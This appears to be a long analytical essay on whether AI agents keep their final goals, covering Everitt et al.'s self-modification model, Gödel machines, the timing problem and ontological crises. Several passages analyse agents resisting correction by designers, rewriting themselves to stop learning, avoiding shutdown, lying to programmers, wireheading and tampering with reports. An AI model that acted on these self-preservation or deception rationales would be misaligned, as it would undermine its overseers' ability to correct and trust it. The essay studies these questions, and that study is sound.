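Yudkowsky illustrates the argument with Gandhi. In the version given by the reference entry *Preference stability*, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi knows what the pill does and expects that he would commit murders if he took it. He refuses because he does not want people to be murdered. He would be content with his new desires after taking the pill, but he gives that no weight when deciding.

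The example is persuasive partly because most people share Gandhi's aim. The same reasoning applies equally to a hired killer who is offered a pill that would make him gentle. He would refuse it because he would kill fewer people if he took it.

LessWrong user erratio asked whether anything could persuade Gandhi to take the pill, such as being the only person who could kill a researcher about to complete a dangerous AI. Gandhi has a reason to take it if he wants as few people as possible to die, but not if he wants never to kill anyone himself. An agent that protects its goal because doing so is useful will stop when protecting the goal is no longer useful.

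Omohundro calls goal protection a drive, by which he means one of the ["]tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted["]. Bostrom finds the word misleading because it suggests an urge that an agent might resist through willpower. He points out that most people fill out their tax returns to avoid trouble, and nobody calls that a drive. He also thinks that for software, keeping a goal is in a sense more fundamental than survival. A program that can copy itself may have no reason to prevent the deletion of one copy, provided that something with the same goal carries on.

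### How an agent evaluates its future

The argument assumes that the agent judges its future by its present goals and correctly predicts how changing those goals would affect its behavior. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out mathematically what happens when either assumption fails.

At each step in Everitt and colleagues' model, the agent chooses an ordinary action and the utility function it will have at the next step, which may be the one it already has. The environment then returns an observation. A utility function u gives each step a score between 0 and 1. The agent adds up the scores it expects, multiplying by a discount factor γ (a number between 0 and 1) for each step of delay, so that later steps count for less. Everitt and colleagues let the agent rewrite itself in any way at any time because they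 reason that if an agent with that much freedom makes only harmless changes, less capable agents will not do worse.

They compare three kinds of agent:

- A **realistic** agent scores the future by its present utility function, and foresees that a rewritten version of itself will act differently.
- An **ignorant** agent also scores the future by its present utility function, but assumes that it will go on acting as it does now, however it is rewritten.
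- A **hedonistic** agent scores each future step by whatever utility function it will have at that step.

Suppose an agent makes 10 paperclips a day and will run for 10 days. At the end of the first day, a programmer offers to rewrite it so that it wants to bake cakes and bakes 10 a day. Each paperclip scores one point under the old goal, each cake scores one point under the new goal, and for simplicity every day counts equally.

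A realistic agent expects 100 points from keeping its goal, 10 for each of the ten days. If it accepts the new goal, it expects 10 points from the first day and nothing from the other nine, because cakes are worth nothing to it, so it refuses. An ignorant agent expects to go on making paperclips whatever the programmer does, so it expects 100 points either way and might accept by accident.

If the agent is hedonistic, it expects 10 points for paperclips and 9 × 10 = 90 for cakes, a total of 100, which is the same as for keeping its goal. The programmer can break this tie by offering an easier goal, such as counting specks of dust, if the agent could count 50 a day. The hedonistic agent then expects 10 + 9 × 50 = 460 points from accepting.

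| Kind of agent | Keeps making paperclips | Accepts the cake goal | Accepts the dust goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Hedonistic | 100 | 100 | 460 |

Everitt and colleagues prove general versions of these results. A hedonistic agent can do no better than to adopt a utility function that gives every possible situation a score of 1, which earns it the highest total the model allows, 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). (Their formal definition also assumes that the hedonistic agent fails to foresee how its conduct will change, but they note that the result does not depend on this.) They also prove that replacing one self-modification with another does not change the value an ignorant agent expects, so it has no reason to seek or avoid damaging itself.

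Their theorem about realistic agents is that if the agent starts out acting optimally by its first utility function, every later version of it will too. The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the current version is optimal by the original utility function and is considering a successor that would act badly after some possible observation. The agent gives every possible observation some probability, so it expects less utility from this successor than from one that would act well in every case, and it would not choose the worse one. The same reasoning applies to the successor it does choose, and to each version after that.

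The theorem allows the agent to rewrite itself any number of times, for instance to run faster, as long as it still acts just as well by the original standard. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that at least one optimal policy involves no self-modification, which left open whether other optimal policies might involve harmful changes.

Everitt and colleagues admit that it is "nearly tautological" that realistic agents do well by their original utility function, since that is what they maximise. The two failures are more informative because they show that high intelligence is not enough to make an agent protect its goals. A brilliant hedonistic agent would find the easiest possible goal sooner than a less intelligent one would. An agent that cared only about the present day would also have no reason to refuse the cakes, however well it could predict the other nine days.

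### Cheating and risky upgrades

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a machine that plays chess through a text interface, with a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic machine would use the bug, but a realistic one would not, because its future self would then have no reason to play well. However, their theorem does not rule out tampering with the program that reports the results. If the realistic machine's goal is to receive reports of victory, it might do this and stop playing chess while keeping its goal.

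Omohundro discusses a similar danger called wireheading, after laboratory rats that pressed a lever to stimulate their own pleasure centres and ignored food. A chess robot has no reason to alter its register of wins if its goal is to win games, but if its goal is to make the number in the register as large as possible, it can simply increase the number. Miller and colleagues conclude that a machine that wireheads has not changed its final goal. Its makers were wrong about what the goal was, and the robot won games only as a means of increasing the number.

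One could likewise say that the hedonistic agent has always had a single goal, to have its current goals satisfied, and never gives it up. This description saves the claim that agents keep their final goals, but if we can redescribe every change of goal as the pursuit of some deeper goal, we can no longer use the claim to predict what a machine will do, such as whether it will keep making paperclips. Distinguishing between the three agents does let us predict this, if we know how the machine evaluates its future.

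Omohundro expects powerful machines to rid themselves of circular preferences and other inconsistencies, because competitors learn to exploit them. He argues that a machine that can examine its own design will look for all such weaknesses, including those nobody has exploited yet. Bostrom thinks the pressure to remove inconsistencies can be weak. Someone whose beliefs break the rules of probability may lose money to a clever bookmaker, but a person who never bets has little reason to correct those beliefs and may save effort by leaving them alone.

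Even if the pressure is strong, it only pushes machines towards consistent preferences, whatever those preferences are about. A chess robot whose goal is a large number in its register can be perfectly consistent, and Omohundro's argument about exploitation gives no reason for its goal to be about chess instead. To build the realistic agent, designers have to solve the engineering problem of connecting its goal to the right things in the world, because rationality alone doesn't make that connection.

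A realistic agent will also sometimes gamble with its goal. Suppose that the programmer offers an upgrade that would let the paperclip agent make 20 paperclips a day for the remaining nine days, but might scramble its goal so badly that it never made another. If q is the probability that the goal survives, the agent expects

10 + 9 × 20 × q = 10 + 180q

paperclips from accepting. This is more than 100 whenever q is greater than one half. If q is 0.6, the agent expects 118 paperclips and accepts, although there is a 40 per cent chance that it will lose its goal.

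This is why Omohundro expects machines to study themselves carefully before altering their own code. An agent that understood its own workings better could raise q, or find a different upgrade that carried no risk. *Preference stability* adds that a less advanced agent may not know how to improve itself while preserving its goals, though it would choose such a method if it knew one. A machine's goals may therefore be least secure while it is still learning how it works, and by the time it can protect them well, they may no longer be the ones its makers gave it.

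### A machine that may rewrite anything

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes an agent that can rewrite its entire program and still has a reason to keep its goal. Schmidhuber named the design after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose 1931 work on mathematical statements that refer to themselves inspired it.

The machine starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world, using any method its designers choose, even a poor one. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its initial code, its utility function, and what its designers know about its environment. It generates possible rewrites of the machine's code and tries to prove that switching to a given rewrite now would lead to higher expected utility than continuing with the current code. When it finds such a proof, the machine makes the change. A rewrite can replace all of the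 machine's code, including the proof search.

If the machine kept its present code, it would still be able to find and make other improvements later. It therefore accepts a rewrite only if accepting it is better than waiting for a better one. The proof must also account for any further rewrites the new code would make, since these are among its consequences. Schmidhuber concludes that the machine doesn't need a separate supervisor to check how it changes itself, nor another to check that supervisor.

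Schmidhuber says that a Gödel machine might even change its utility function, but only if it could prove that the new one was better according to the old one. It could also change this test on the same condition. Its goal is therefore protected but not locked. Unlike the engineers' machine with its protected memory, a Gödel machine can rewrite all of its software. Schmidhuber regards this as a strength because the machine could not improve any part it was unable to change.

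The machine is cautious about every kind of change because it needs a proof first. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system able to express arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine may have to ignore some excellent rewrites. Schmidhuber says this should not worry anyone, since "humans cannot do much either" without a proof. But people often adopt methods that merely look promising, and some of them work. Schmidhuber can reply that the machine need not be certain a rewrite will succeed, because it may prove statements about probabilities and averages. It would still have to rely on its axioms for those probabilities.

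A Gödel machine's goal is therefore stable because the machine judges changes to itself by its present goal and because it makes only changes it has proved to be improvements. Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument uses only the first reason. A machine that relied on estimates instead of proofs would make more mistakes, including some about its goal, but it would still try to keep the goal it had.

Deutsch might object that an agent like this would be a poor scientist, and Everitt and colleagues partly support him. To avoid getting stuck with a wrong picture of the world, an agent often has to try things that look unpromising. This usually lowers the utility it expects, so a realistic agent may rewrite itself to stop exploring. Schmidhuber thinks that his machine would explore whenever it could show that the knowledge was likely to be worth the resources required. Both can be right, because the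 machine would keep the experiments that looked worthwhile given its present beliefs and drop the rest. That is sensible unless its beliefs are wrong in a way that only one of the dropped experiments would reveal. For example, an agent that wanted electricity in 1900 might have had no reason to study uranium.

Everitt and colleagues also note that a realistic agent given the wrong utility function will resist its designers' attempts to correct it. Some designers hope to avoid this by having a machine learn its goals from people, so that its utility function changes as it learns. But a realistic agent of this kind would want to rewrite itself to stop learning, because it would judge later utility functions by its present one and find them worse. Goal protection can therefore preserve an early, crude goal that the designers meant to be provisional.

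### When changing a goal serves it

An agent has a reason to change its final goal only if having the new goal brings it something that acting differently would not. A café might offer to pay the paperclip agent in steel for every cake it bakes. If the steel were enough for 30 paperclips a day, the agent should start baking, but it could do so and still care only about paperclips.

Bostrom lists four circumstances in which an agent may change its final goals. In one, the agent's goals are partly about its own goals, as when it wants to become an agent moved by compassion. Omohundro gives a more extreme example, a machine whose utility is the total time during which the utility function stored inside it has the value zero. The machine does best by overwriting that function. He thinks nobody would want to build such a machine.

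An agent may also have reason to delete part of a goal that takes up too much memory. Suppose that part of the paperclip machine's utility function specifies how to count paperclips inside black holes, and that the memory storing it could otherwise help to make five more paperclips. If there is one chance in a thousand that the machine will ever need this part, and having it would then be worth 1,000 paperclips, its expected value is only one paperclip, so the machine should delete it. Miller and colleagues distinguish this from a goal that depends on a fact. An agent might want one thing if a certain mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. When it finds out which, its behaviour may change completely, but its utility function need not change, except to save memory by dropping the part it no longer needs.

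The remaining two circumstances involve other agents. Someone may prefer that the machine had a different goal and reward it for changing. The machine may also change its goal to frustrate someone. In an example Miller and colleagues discuss, a paperclip maximiser expects to meet enemies who will want to harm it. It openly changes its utility function so that it hates green paperclips. Its enemies then make green paperclips to spite it, so the universe contains more paperclips than it otherwise would.

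Finally, Bostrom considers an agent that needs others to trust it. Miller and colleagues imagine a machine that cares only about paperclips and promises to reward a woman called Alice if she helps it. Once she has helped, rewarding her would only leave it with fewer paperclips, so the machine would break its promise. Alice foresees this and refuses to help. If the machine visibly changed its utility function so that it hated breaking promises, she would help, and it could end up with more paperclips even after rewarding her.

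People often rely on reputation to discourage cheating, because someone who cheats today will find it harder to do business tomorrow. Miller and colleagues argue that reputation would work less well for a machine that can rewrite itself. After cheating one customer, it could make itself honest and show its new code to the next, so it would have less to lose by cheating.

These exceptions fall outside the theorem about realistic agents, which is valid under some simplifying assumptions. Everitt and colleagues assume that what the agent observes next does not depend on how it has rewritten itself, which excludes cases where others might read its code and treat it differently because of its goals. They also assume that the agent's utility function does not depend on how it rewrites itself, which excludes agents with preferences about their own goals, and that storage uses no resources.

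### Blackmail and commitments

Miller and colleagues apply the same reasoning to blackmail. Suppose a paperclip machine expects to end up with 1,000 paperclips. A blackmailer who knows how the machine will respond threatens to destroy 500 of them unless it hands over steel that would have made 100. The machine will have 900 paperclips if it complies and 500 if it refuses, so it complies.

Before any blackmailer arrives, the machine could change its utility function to

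U′ = number of paperclips − 1,000 if it has ever given in to blackmail.

Under U′, paying would score 900 − 1,000 = −100 and refusing would score 500, so the machine would refuse. A blackmailer who can see this has nothing to gain and will probably leave the machine alone. If so, the machine ends up with 1,000 paperclips instead of 900, so making the change is better by its original goal.

The change is risky because some blackmailers may not believe that the machine has changed, and some may carry out their threats from spite. If the probability that a blackmailer carries out the threat is p, the machine expects 1,000 − 500p paperclips, so the change is worth making only if p is less than one fifth. Both sides could also change themselves in this way. In another of Miller and colleagues' examples, two agents get nothing unless they agree on how to divide $100. An agent that visibly hates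 receiving less than $80 will do well against an ordinary opponent, but two such agents will both get nothing.

The machine would also have to decide what counts as blackmail. Miller and colleagues point out that a barista withholds a latte until the customer pays, and nobody thinks the customer should refuse on principle. A machine with a badly specified aversion to threats might be unable to trade.

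The machine also would not make itself completely honest. Miller and colleagues describe a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the enemy knows that the defender cannot lie, it infers from the defender's silence that the castle is weak and destroys it. If the defender can lie, the enemy learns nothing from what it says and raids the fields instead. Suppose the defender loses 100 if the castle is destroyed and 20 if the fields are raided. An honest defender loses 100 half the time, or 50 on average, whereas one that can lie always loses 20. An agent that changes its goals to serve its old ones will therefore make itself honest only where honesty serves the old ones.

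### Whether the old goal is still in charge

In all these cases the agent uses its old goal to decide whether to make the change. So one might say that it has not really revised anything, and that changing its utility function is just an unusual way of making paperclips. Bostrom mentions a case in which this is literally true. An agent that treats its own choices as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will choose might adopt an altruistic goal as a sign that the others will too. He points out that the agent could get the same result by keeping its old goal and always acting as if it had the altruistic one.

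But pretending to have a different goal isn't always enough for an agent that has to convince others. Actually adopting the new goal served the old one, but many of the agent's later decisions may not. If a blackmailer turns up anyway, the machine with the utility function U′ will let him destroy 500 paperclips, even though it could have saved most of them by giving up steel for 100. It is then no longer doing what its old goal recommends, and it would not change back if it could.

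Miller and colleagues imagine a machine that gives up part of its devotion to paperclips so that its programmers will not switch it off. When it later becomes powerful enough to do as it likes, it no longer wants to turn people into paperclips. It worries that its former self may have hidden a virus in its code to restore the old goal, so it protects the new one by using considerable resources to search for the virus. The machine has really revised its goal, although it never concluded that there was anything wrong with wanting paperclips.

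A series of such revisions can leave an agent opposed to what it first wanted. In another example from Miller and colleagues, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance. To make it binding, each changes its utility function to value both products equally. They then unexpectedly meet a third machine that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its preferences.

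Suppose a war would leave the universe with 100 paperclips and 100 thumbtacks, while submission would leave it with no paperclips and 300 thumbtacks. The allies' shared utility function gives war a score of ½ × 100 + ½ × 100 = 100 and submission a score of ½ × 0 + ½ × 300 = 150, so they submit. The machine that once cared only about paperclips now wants to get rid of them, even though each choice it made was the best one according to its goal at the time.

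Miller and colleagues suggest that the paperclip maximiser should have protected itself when it joined the alliance. It could have added a condition that it would change its utility function again only if the change was also an improvement by its original one. But partners may trust a machine less if it still consults its old goal, so the maximiser could lose some of the trust that it changed its goal to gain.

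How much an agent would change its goals to influence others depends on how powerful the others are. Miller and colleagues think that an agent far more powerful than everyone else would have no reason to do so, while one with a few powerful neighbours would make some changes. They also describe an extreme case in which many equally advanced machines compete for scarce resources, and any that falls slightly behind dies. If a machine can gain an advantage by caring a little more about being a good ally and a little less about paperclips, it has to do so to survive. Its rivals do the same, until all of them care about almost nothing except being good allies. The machines could avoid this by agreeing to limit how much they change their goals, but each would be tempted to cheat.

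That conclusion rests on very strong assumptions, and Miller and colleagues support it with informal examples rather than a proof. It is much more plausible that an agent's goals are merely less secure when it lives among equals than when it dominates everyone else. This applies to the future Deutsch prefers, in which AGIs live as members of a society. But he expects AGIs' goals to change because the AGIs will criticise them, whereas the machines Miller and colleagues describe change their goals because other people can see those goals and respond.

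The same applies to goals that people would like a machine to keep. Bostrom claims that a friendly superintelligence would not deliberately give up its friendliness, but this is most likely to hold if the machine has no rivals. If it had to bargain with powerful, hostile rivals, it might give up part of its concern for human beings to protect them. It would then care less about them when it made the next bargain.

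## Whether it is irrational to abandon a final goal

Omohundro and Bostrom assume that an agent makes a mistake if it gives up a final goal when doing so does nothing to achieve that goal. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) disagree in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that an agent can take every step its goal requires while it has the goal, and no longer needs to take those steps once it has dropped it. So there is never a time at which the agent has a goal and fails to take the means to it. They call this the timing problem.

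Southan and colleagues dispute the part of Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis that concerns keeping one's final goals. The thesis holds that certain things, such as staying alive, acquiring resources and keeping one's final goals, are useful for almost any final goal, and that many intelligent agents will therefore pursue them. Bostrom means this to cover minds unlike any that exist, so he can't rely on what people happen to be like. Southan and colleagues conclude that he would have to show that rationality itself requires an agent to keep its goals, whatever they are.

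### Two kinds of rationality

Means-rationality is taking suitable means to one's ends, and ends-rationality is choosing or revising those ends for reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* gives the example of a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows that he can do so only by pressing a certain button. If he intends to press it, he is means-rational, because his intentions fit together. Someone who thinks that reasons depend on what is really valuable would say that he has no reason to want the war, and so no reason to press the button.

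Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction and planning, which covers only means-rationality. Southan and colleagues therefore consider a superintelligence that is not ends-rational. An ends-rational one could obviously change its goals, because it might find reasons to.

Philosophers state the requirement of means-rationality in two ways. Suppose Tom intends to catch the six o'clock train and believes he will miss it unless he sets an alarm.

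- **Narrow scope:** If Tom intends to catch the train and believes that he must set an alarm to do so, then rationality requires him to intend to set the alarm.
- **Wide scope:** Rationality requires Tom to make the following true: if he intends to catch the train and believes that he must set an alarm to do so, then he intends to set the alarm.

On the narrow-scope view, as long as Tom intends to catch the train and believes that the alarm is necessary, he can comply only by intending to set it. The wide-scope view forbids only having that intention and belief without intending to set the alarm, so Tom can also comply by giving up the train, or by learning that his neighbour's dog will wake him at five. The madman's case shows why many philosophers prefer the wide-scope view. On the narrow-scope view, rationality requires him to press the button, but on the wide-scope view he can also be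 rational by giving up the war.

The wide-scope view seems to help Southan and colleagues because it lets an agent comply by dropping an end, but the agent must drop it before passing up the means. Tom is rational if he gives up on catching the train and then goes to bed without setting the alarm. If he leaves the alarm unset while still intending to catch the train and believing that he needs an alarm, he is irrational that night, even if he will no longer want to catch it when he wakes up.

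### Marian and the wall

In a simplified version of an example from Southan and colleagues, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. On the first day she can press a button that will preserve her goal. She knows that if she doesn't press it, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish the wall.

On day 1 Marian wants a blue wall and paints half of it, but does not press the button. On day 2 she no longer wants a blue wall and does no painting. Southan and colleagues hold that she is means-rational throughout, because she worked towards the goal while she had it, and means-rationality doesn't require people to pursue goals they no longer have.

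The main objection is that she is irrational on day 1, when she decides not to press the button. She still wants the wall to be blue. She knows that it won't be unless she keeps wanting it, and that she won't keep wanting it unless she presses. Pressing is therefore a necessary means to her goal, just as buying paint was. Similarly, someone who plans to paint on Tuesday but pours away the paint on Monday is irrational on Monday, even though the wall isn't affected until Tuesday.

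Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection and accept part of it. They agree that an agent normally violates means-rationality if it ensures now that it will later lack the means it needs. But they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself. If Marian pours away the paint, she will wake up wanting a blue wall and unable to finish it, whereas if she leaves the button alone, she will wake up not wanting one. In the second case, she is setting herself up to fail at a goal she has now but will not have when she fails, and they think means-rationality permits this.

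The reply has some intuitive appeal, because people who plan to paint a wall think about brushes and ladders, and rarely about whether they will keep wanting to paint it. It can seem odd to treat one's own will as equipment that needs maintenance. But Marian knows what will happen to her will overnight, and pressing a button is as ordinary an act as fetching a ladder.

The reply also depends on a principle that has implausible consequences elsewhere. Suppose that a dying man wants his daughter to inherit his house, and knows that she will get it only if he signs a will tonight. He is able to sign it but doesn't. He dies in the morning, and the house goes to a cousin. He has no goals by then, so he never fails to achieve a goal while he still has it. Yet he was plainly irrational when he wanted his daughter to have the house and didn't sign the will. Southan and colleagues could say that their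 exception doesn't cover him, since what was missing was a signature, not a goal. But their justification for the exception applies equally to him, so they would need a different one.

Marian is therefore irrational for as long as she wants the wall to be blue and refuses to press the button. On the wide-scope view, she could avoid this by giving up the goal before she makes the choice. If she had lost interest at teatime, she would have had no reason to press the button at six. Southan and colleagues are right that an agent that has already stopped caring about a goal does not violate means-rationality by failing to pursue it. But this is not enough for their argument, because if Marian had foreseen at noon that she would lose interest at teatime, she would have had a reason at noon to prevent it.

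### Today's goal or each day's goal

Some critics trace the dispute to how an agent scores its future. Let s_t be the state of the world on day t, and let V_t(s_t) be how well that state satisfies the goal that the agent has on day t. An agent making a decision on day 0 could try to maximise either of two totals:

Scored by today's goal: E[Σ V_0(s_t)]

Scored by each day's goal: E[Σ V_t(s_t)]

The sums cover all the days the agent is considering, and E is the expected value. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent uses the first formula, and their hedonistic agent uses the second. The paperclip maximiser in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) also uses the first formula when someone suggests that it should preserve ecosystems instead of making paperclips.

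Suppose that if Marian loses her goal, all she will want on day 2 is to read, and she will read. She gets one point if day 2 satisfies the goal she uses to score it.

| How Marian scores day 2 | She presses and finishes the wall | She does not press and reads |
|---|---|---|
| By the goal she has on day 1 | 1 | 0 |
| By the goal she has on day 2 | 1 | 1 |

She should press the button under the first method, but under the second it makes no difference whether she does. Critics have accused Southan and colleagues of assuming either the second method or an agent that never considers the future.

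In an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan denies both charges. The paper claims only that giving up a goal leaves nothing dissatisfied, not that it satisfies anything. In another example, Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. She abandons the goal on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday. A critic who counts the slices she refuses finds one failure, but Southan finds none, because she no longer had the goal when she refused.

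This suggests a third method of scoring, which counts only failures at goals the agent has at the time. Marian would still have no reason to press the button, but she would have a reason to drop any goal she might fail to achieve. If there is a 10% chance that rain will stop her painting on day 2, pressing the button gives her an expected 0.1 failures, while leaving it alone and reading gives her none. An agent that scored its future this way would try to drop every difficult goal it had.

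Southan doesn't predict that agents will do this, and says that the argument is not about what would satisfy an agent most. But the argument still needs a reason to treat the unfinished wall as irrelevant to Marian's decision on day 1, when she still wants it finished. The example gives her the goal of having a blue wall, but not the separate goal of avoiding failure at whatever she happens to want.

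The underlying disagreement is about what it is to have a goal. Southan defines a goal as an end that an agent intends to bring about, and a person can intend something without minding whether the intention will last. A stamp collector may not mind that he will lose interest by spring, because he wants stamps only for as long as he is interested in them. Most parents don't care about their children in this way. They would refuse a pill that made them indifferent to their children, even if they knew they wouldn't regret taking it.

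Dropping a goal like the parents' is means-irrational, but an agent makes no mistake by dropping a goal like the stamp collector's. The first formula misdescribes what an agent with the stamp collector's kind of goal wants. Southan and colleagues can fairly say that rationality doesn't determine which kind of goal a machine will have. Omohundro and Bostrom therefore need to assume that the agent wants an outcome to happen even if it later stops wanting it. This is a natural assumption about the paperclip physicist, because its utility function depends on the number of paperclips, not on who wants them.

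### What the timing problem leaves open

Southan accepts that keeping a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that keeping it is therefore usually rational. Southan argues only that abandoning the goal is not instrumentally irrational, and does not predict what any agent will do. The argument does not apply to locked goals.

An agent may have other reasons to keep its goals. If Gandhi believes that murder is wrong, he has a moral reason to refuse a pill that would make him a murderer. A goal may also be good for the person who has it. Southan imagines the last human on earth giving up the goal of having consistent values. If consistency made this person's life better, abandoning it was a mistake, though not a failure of means-rationality. Bostrom can't rely on either kind of reason, because he wants his thesis to apply to machines that may have no well-being, and to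 hold even if there are no moral truths.

Southan also finds it plausible that people will build machines that protect their goals, since people tend to protect theirs and current AI systems seem to do so to some extent. This argument applies to fewer minds than Bostrom's, because it assumes that a superintelligence will not be completely alien.

### How often an arbitrary agent would keep its goals

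Even if rationality permits an agent to drop its goals, most agents may still have more reason to keep them. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow investigates this by imagining a superintelligence, Sia, whose desires nobody knows. Sia gives every possible future a number for how much she desires it. Gallow treats these numbers as independent random draws, with no future expected to get a higher number than another, and asks whether anyone could still predict what Sia will do.

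In a single choice between two acts, nobody could predict which one Sia would choose, because her desires are as likely to favour one as the other. A choice about her own desires can be different if she will have another choice to make afterwards. Suppose Sia can keep her desires or change them, and will then choose between outcomes A and B. If she changes her desires, she will choose B.

Suppose Sia cares only about whether she gets A or B, and is equally likely to prefer either. If she prefers A, she should keep her desires, because otherwise she will end up with B. If she prefers B, she will get it either way, so she is indifferent about whether to keep her desires. She therefore never has a reason to change her desires and often has a reason to keep them. If she tosses a coin whenever she is indifferent, she will keep them three times out of four.

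Sia might also care whether her desires change. She can then reach three different futures: she keeps her desires and gets A, keeps them and gets B, or changes them and gets B. If she keeps them, she can choose the better of the first two, so she will change them only if she likes the third best. If the values she assigns to the three futures come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so the probability that she keeps her desires is two thirds. Gallow says only that it is more than one half.

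This tendency is much weaker than the paperclip example suggests. About one in three Sias with random desires would choose to change them, even though each judges every future by her current desires. They would do so because they happened to value the change itself, and random desires aren't biased against change.

In some decisions, changing a goal is the only way to achieve it. Gallow imagines that Sia's sole goal is to press the left of two buttons as often as possible, but pressing either button makes her want only to press the other. If she never does anything that would change her goal, she will never press the left button. If she does press it, she will then alternate between the two buttons, so half of her presses will serve the goal she has now.

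Gallow nonetheless calls desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, and expects the same mechanism to operate in many other decisions. But he doesn't estimate how often an agent would face such decisions, so his result gives no overall probability that a superintelligence would keep its goals. It also doesn't answer Southan and colleagues, who dispute that an agent has to score its whole future by its present desires, as Sia does.

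Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, proves related results about power. By one of his definitions, an agent has more power in one position than in another if it could bring about everything it could in the other position, and more. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose the position that gives it more power in this sense. Tarsney mentions keeping one's final goals as something almost any agent might find useful, but his theorems don't show this, because he assumes that agents are certain their goals will not change.

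If Tarsney dropped that assumption, his reasoning would probably support Gallow's. Once Sia has changed her desires, she will always choose B, so she can in effect no longer bring about A. But this argument would also rely on her present desires to judge the future.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) doesn't discuss whether agents would preserve their goals, but two of its criticisms of related arguments apply here. Thorstad distinguishes the claim that something would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others.

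Similarly, a machine might care about both paperclips and honesty. If it could keep its goal of making paperclips only by lying to its programmers, it might tell the truth and let them remove the goal. An agent with many goals may find it useful to keep each of them but still not be willing to do whatever that takes. The paperclip physicist has only one final goal, so it has no other final goal to weigh against keeping it.

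Thorstad also doubts that counting possible desires reveals much about how a particular machine will behave. He is criticising a theorem by AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues, which shows that, in a certain sense, most rearrangements of an agent's values would favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he gives to these two outcomes would reverse his preference, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have preferred robbing her.

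The same doubt applies to Gallow's calculation, and Gallow accepts random desires only for the sake of argument. The probability of two thirds describes a machine whose makers had no influence on what it wants. Training might make a machine much more attached to its goals, or less attached, and calculations about random desires can't show which.

### What Deutsch gains

For Deutsch to be right, a creative mind must be able to give up its final goal without malfunctioning. If Southan and colleagues are right, the paperclip physicist could do so, and Bostrom could not call that irrational. But if the physicist's goal concerns only how many paperclips there are, the delay objection succeeds, and abandoning the goal would be a mistake by the physicist's own standard. Deutsch would then have to show that the physicist would come to have a different standard.

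Even if the timing problem removes the barrier completely, it gives the physicist no reason to change its goal. Deutsch thinks people improve their objectives by criticising them, but an agent that is merely free to drop a goal could do so on a whim. A machine that cared about humans would be equally free to stop caring about them. Southan and colleagues set aside agents that choose their ends for reasons, and those are the agents Deutsch has in mind. For his argument to succeed, the physicist would have to find something wrong with making paperclips and be motivated by that to change its goal.

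## Whether a goal keeps its meaning as an agent learns

The paperclip physicist might stop turning the world into bent wire without finding anything wrong with its goal, if it changed its mind about what a paperclip is. Omohundro and Bostrom describe agents that compare futures by their final goals, and they mostly assume that an agent can tell which futures contain what it wants. But an agent recognises paperclips using its model of the world, and a physicist's work is to replace parts of that model.

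*Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) raises an awkward case for a machine whose goal is to make paperclips. Suppose the machine has turned all the paper in the world, and everyone who might have used it, into objects exactly like the paperclips on our desks. None of these objects will ever hold two sheets together. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, they are not paperclips, and a machine that understood this in advance would leave the people and the paper alone.

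Petersen also asks whether staples count as paperclips, or a clip 20 nanometres long, or one so flimsy that it would snap at a touch, or one in a computer simulation. Builders can answer some of these questions beforehand, but not all. Showing the machine a sample and telling it to make more things like that would not be enough, because the sample also has a history and dust on its surface, and the builders would have to specify which features the new things should share.

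These questions were open from the start, so the machine could face them without learning any new physics. Builders could settle the main one with a rule that ignores use and counts only objects of a certain alloy, shape and size, within stated tolerances. Petersen admits that this might work, and that a machine with such a simple goal would still be very dangerous.

### Technical definitions

The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig thinks Petersen concedes too much. In *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), he points out that technical terms depend on other technical terms, and all of them on scientific theories. Since 1983 the metre has been defined as the distance that light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second. An agent that measures paperclips in millimetres therefore relies on a theory of light and time. If that theory turns out to be wrong or confused, the agent will have to reinterpret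 its goal or abandon it as meaningless.

Totschnig compares this with being given a goal that mentions the aether or phlogiston. Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. Suppose one of them had built a machine to collect as much phlogiston as possible, and the machine then discovered that there was no such thing. Its goal is impossible if it understands its instructions as the chemist did, but if it understands them as he would have if he had known modern chemistry, it has to work out what he would have wanted instead. It might collect hydrogen, which some chemists of the time took to be phlogiston, or charcoal, which they thought was full of it.

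Phlogiston is an extreme case, and the metre is a more encouraging one. The standard metre was a platinum bar in 1799, and in 1960 it became a certain number of wavelengths of light from krypton. Physics changed enormously between 1799 and 1983, when the metre was redefined again, but each new definition kept the length almost exactly the same, so factories did not have to replace their machines. Totschnig has shown that no definition is immune to a change of theory, but not that most goals would shift very far, and he admits that his estimate of the shift is speculative.

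### Translating a goal into a new model

An ontological crisis occurs when an agent discovers that the terms used to state its goal do not match the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) gives the example of a machine that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its makers define temperature by the movement of atoms, as in classical physics. The machine then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its model of the world may no longer include them.

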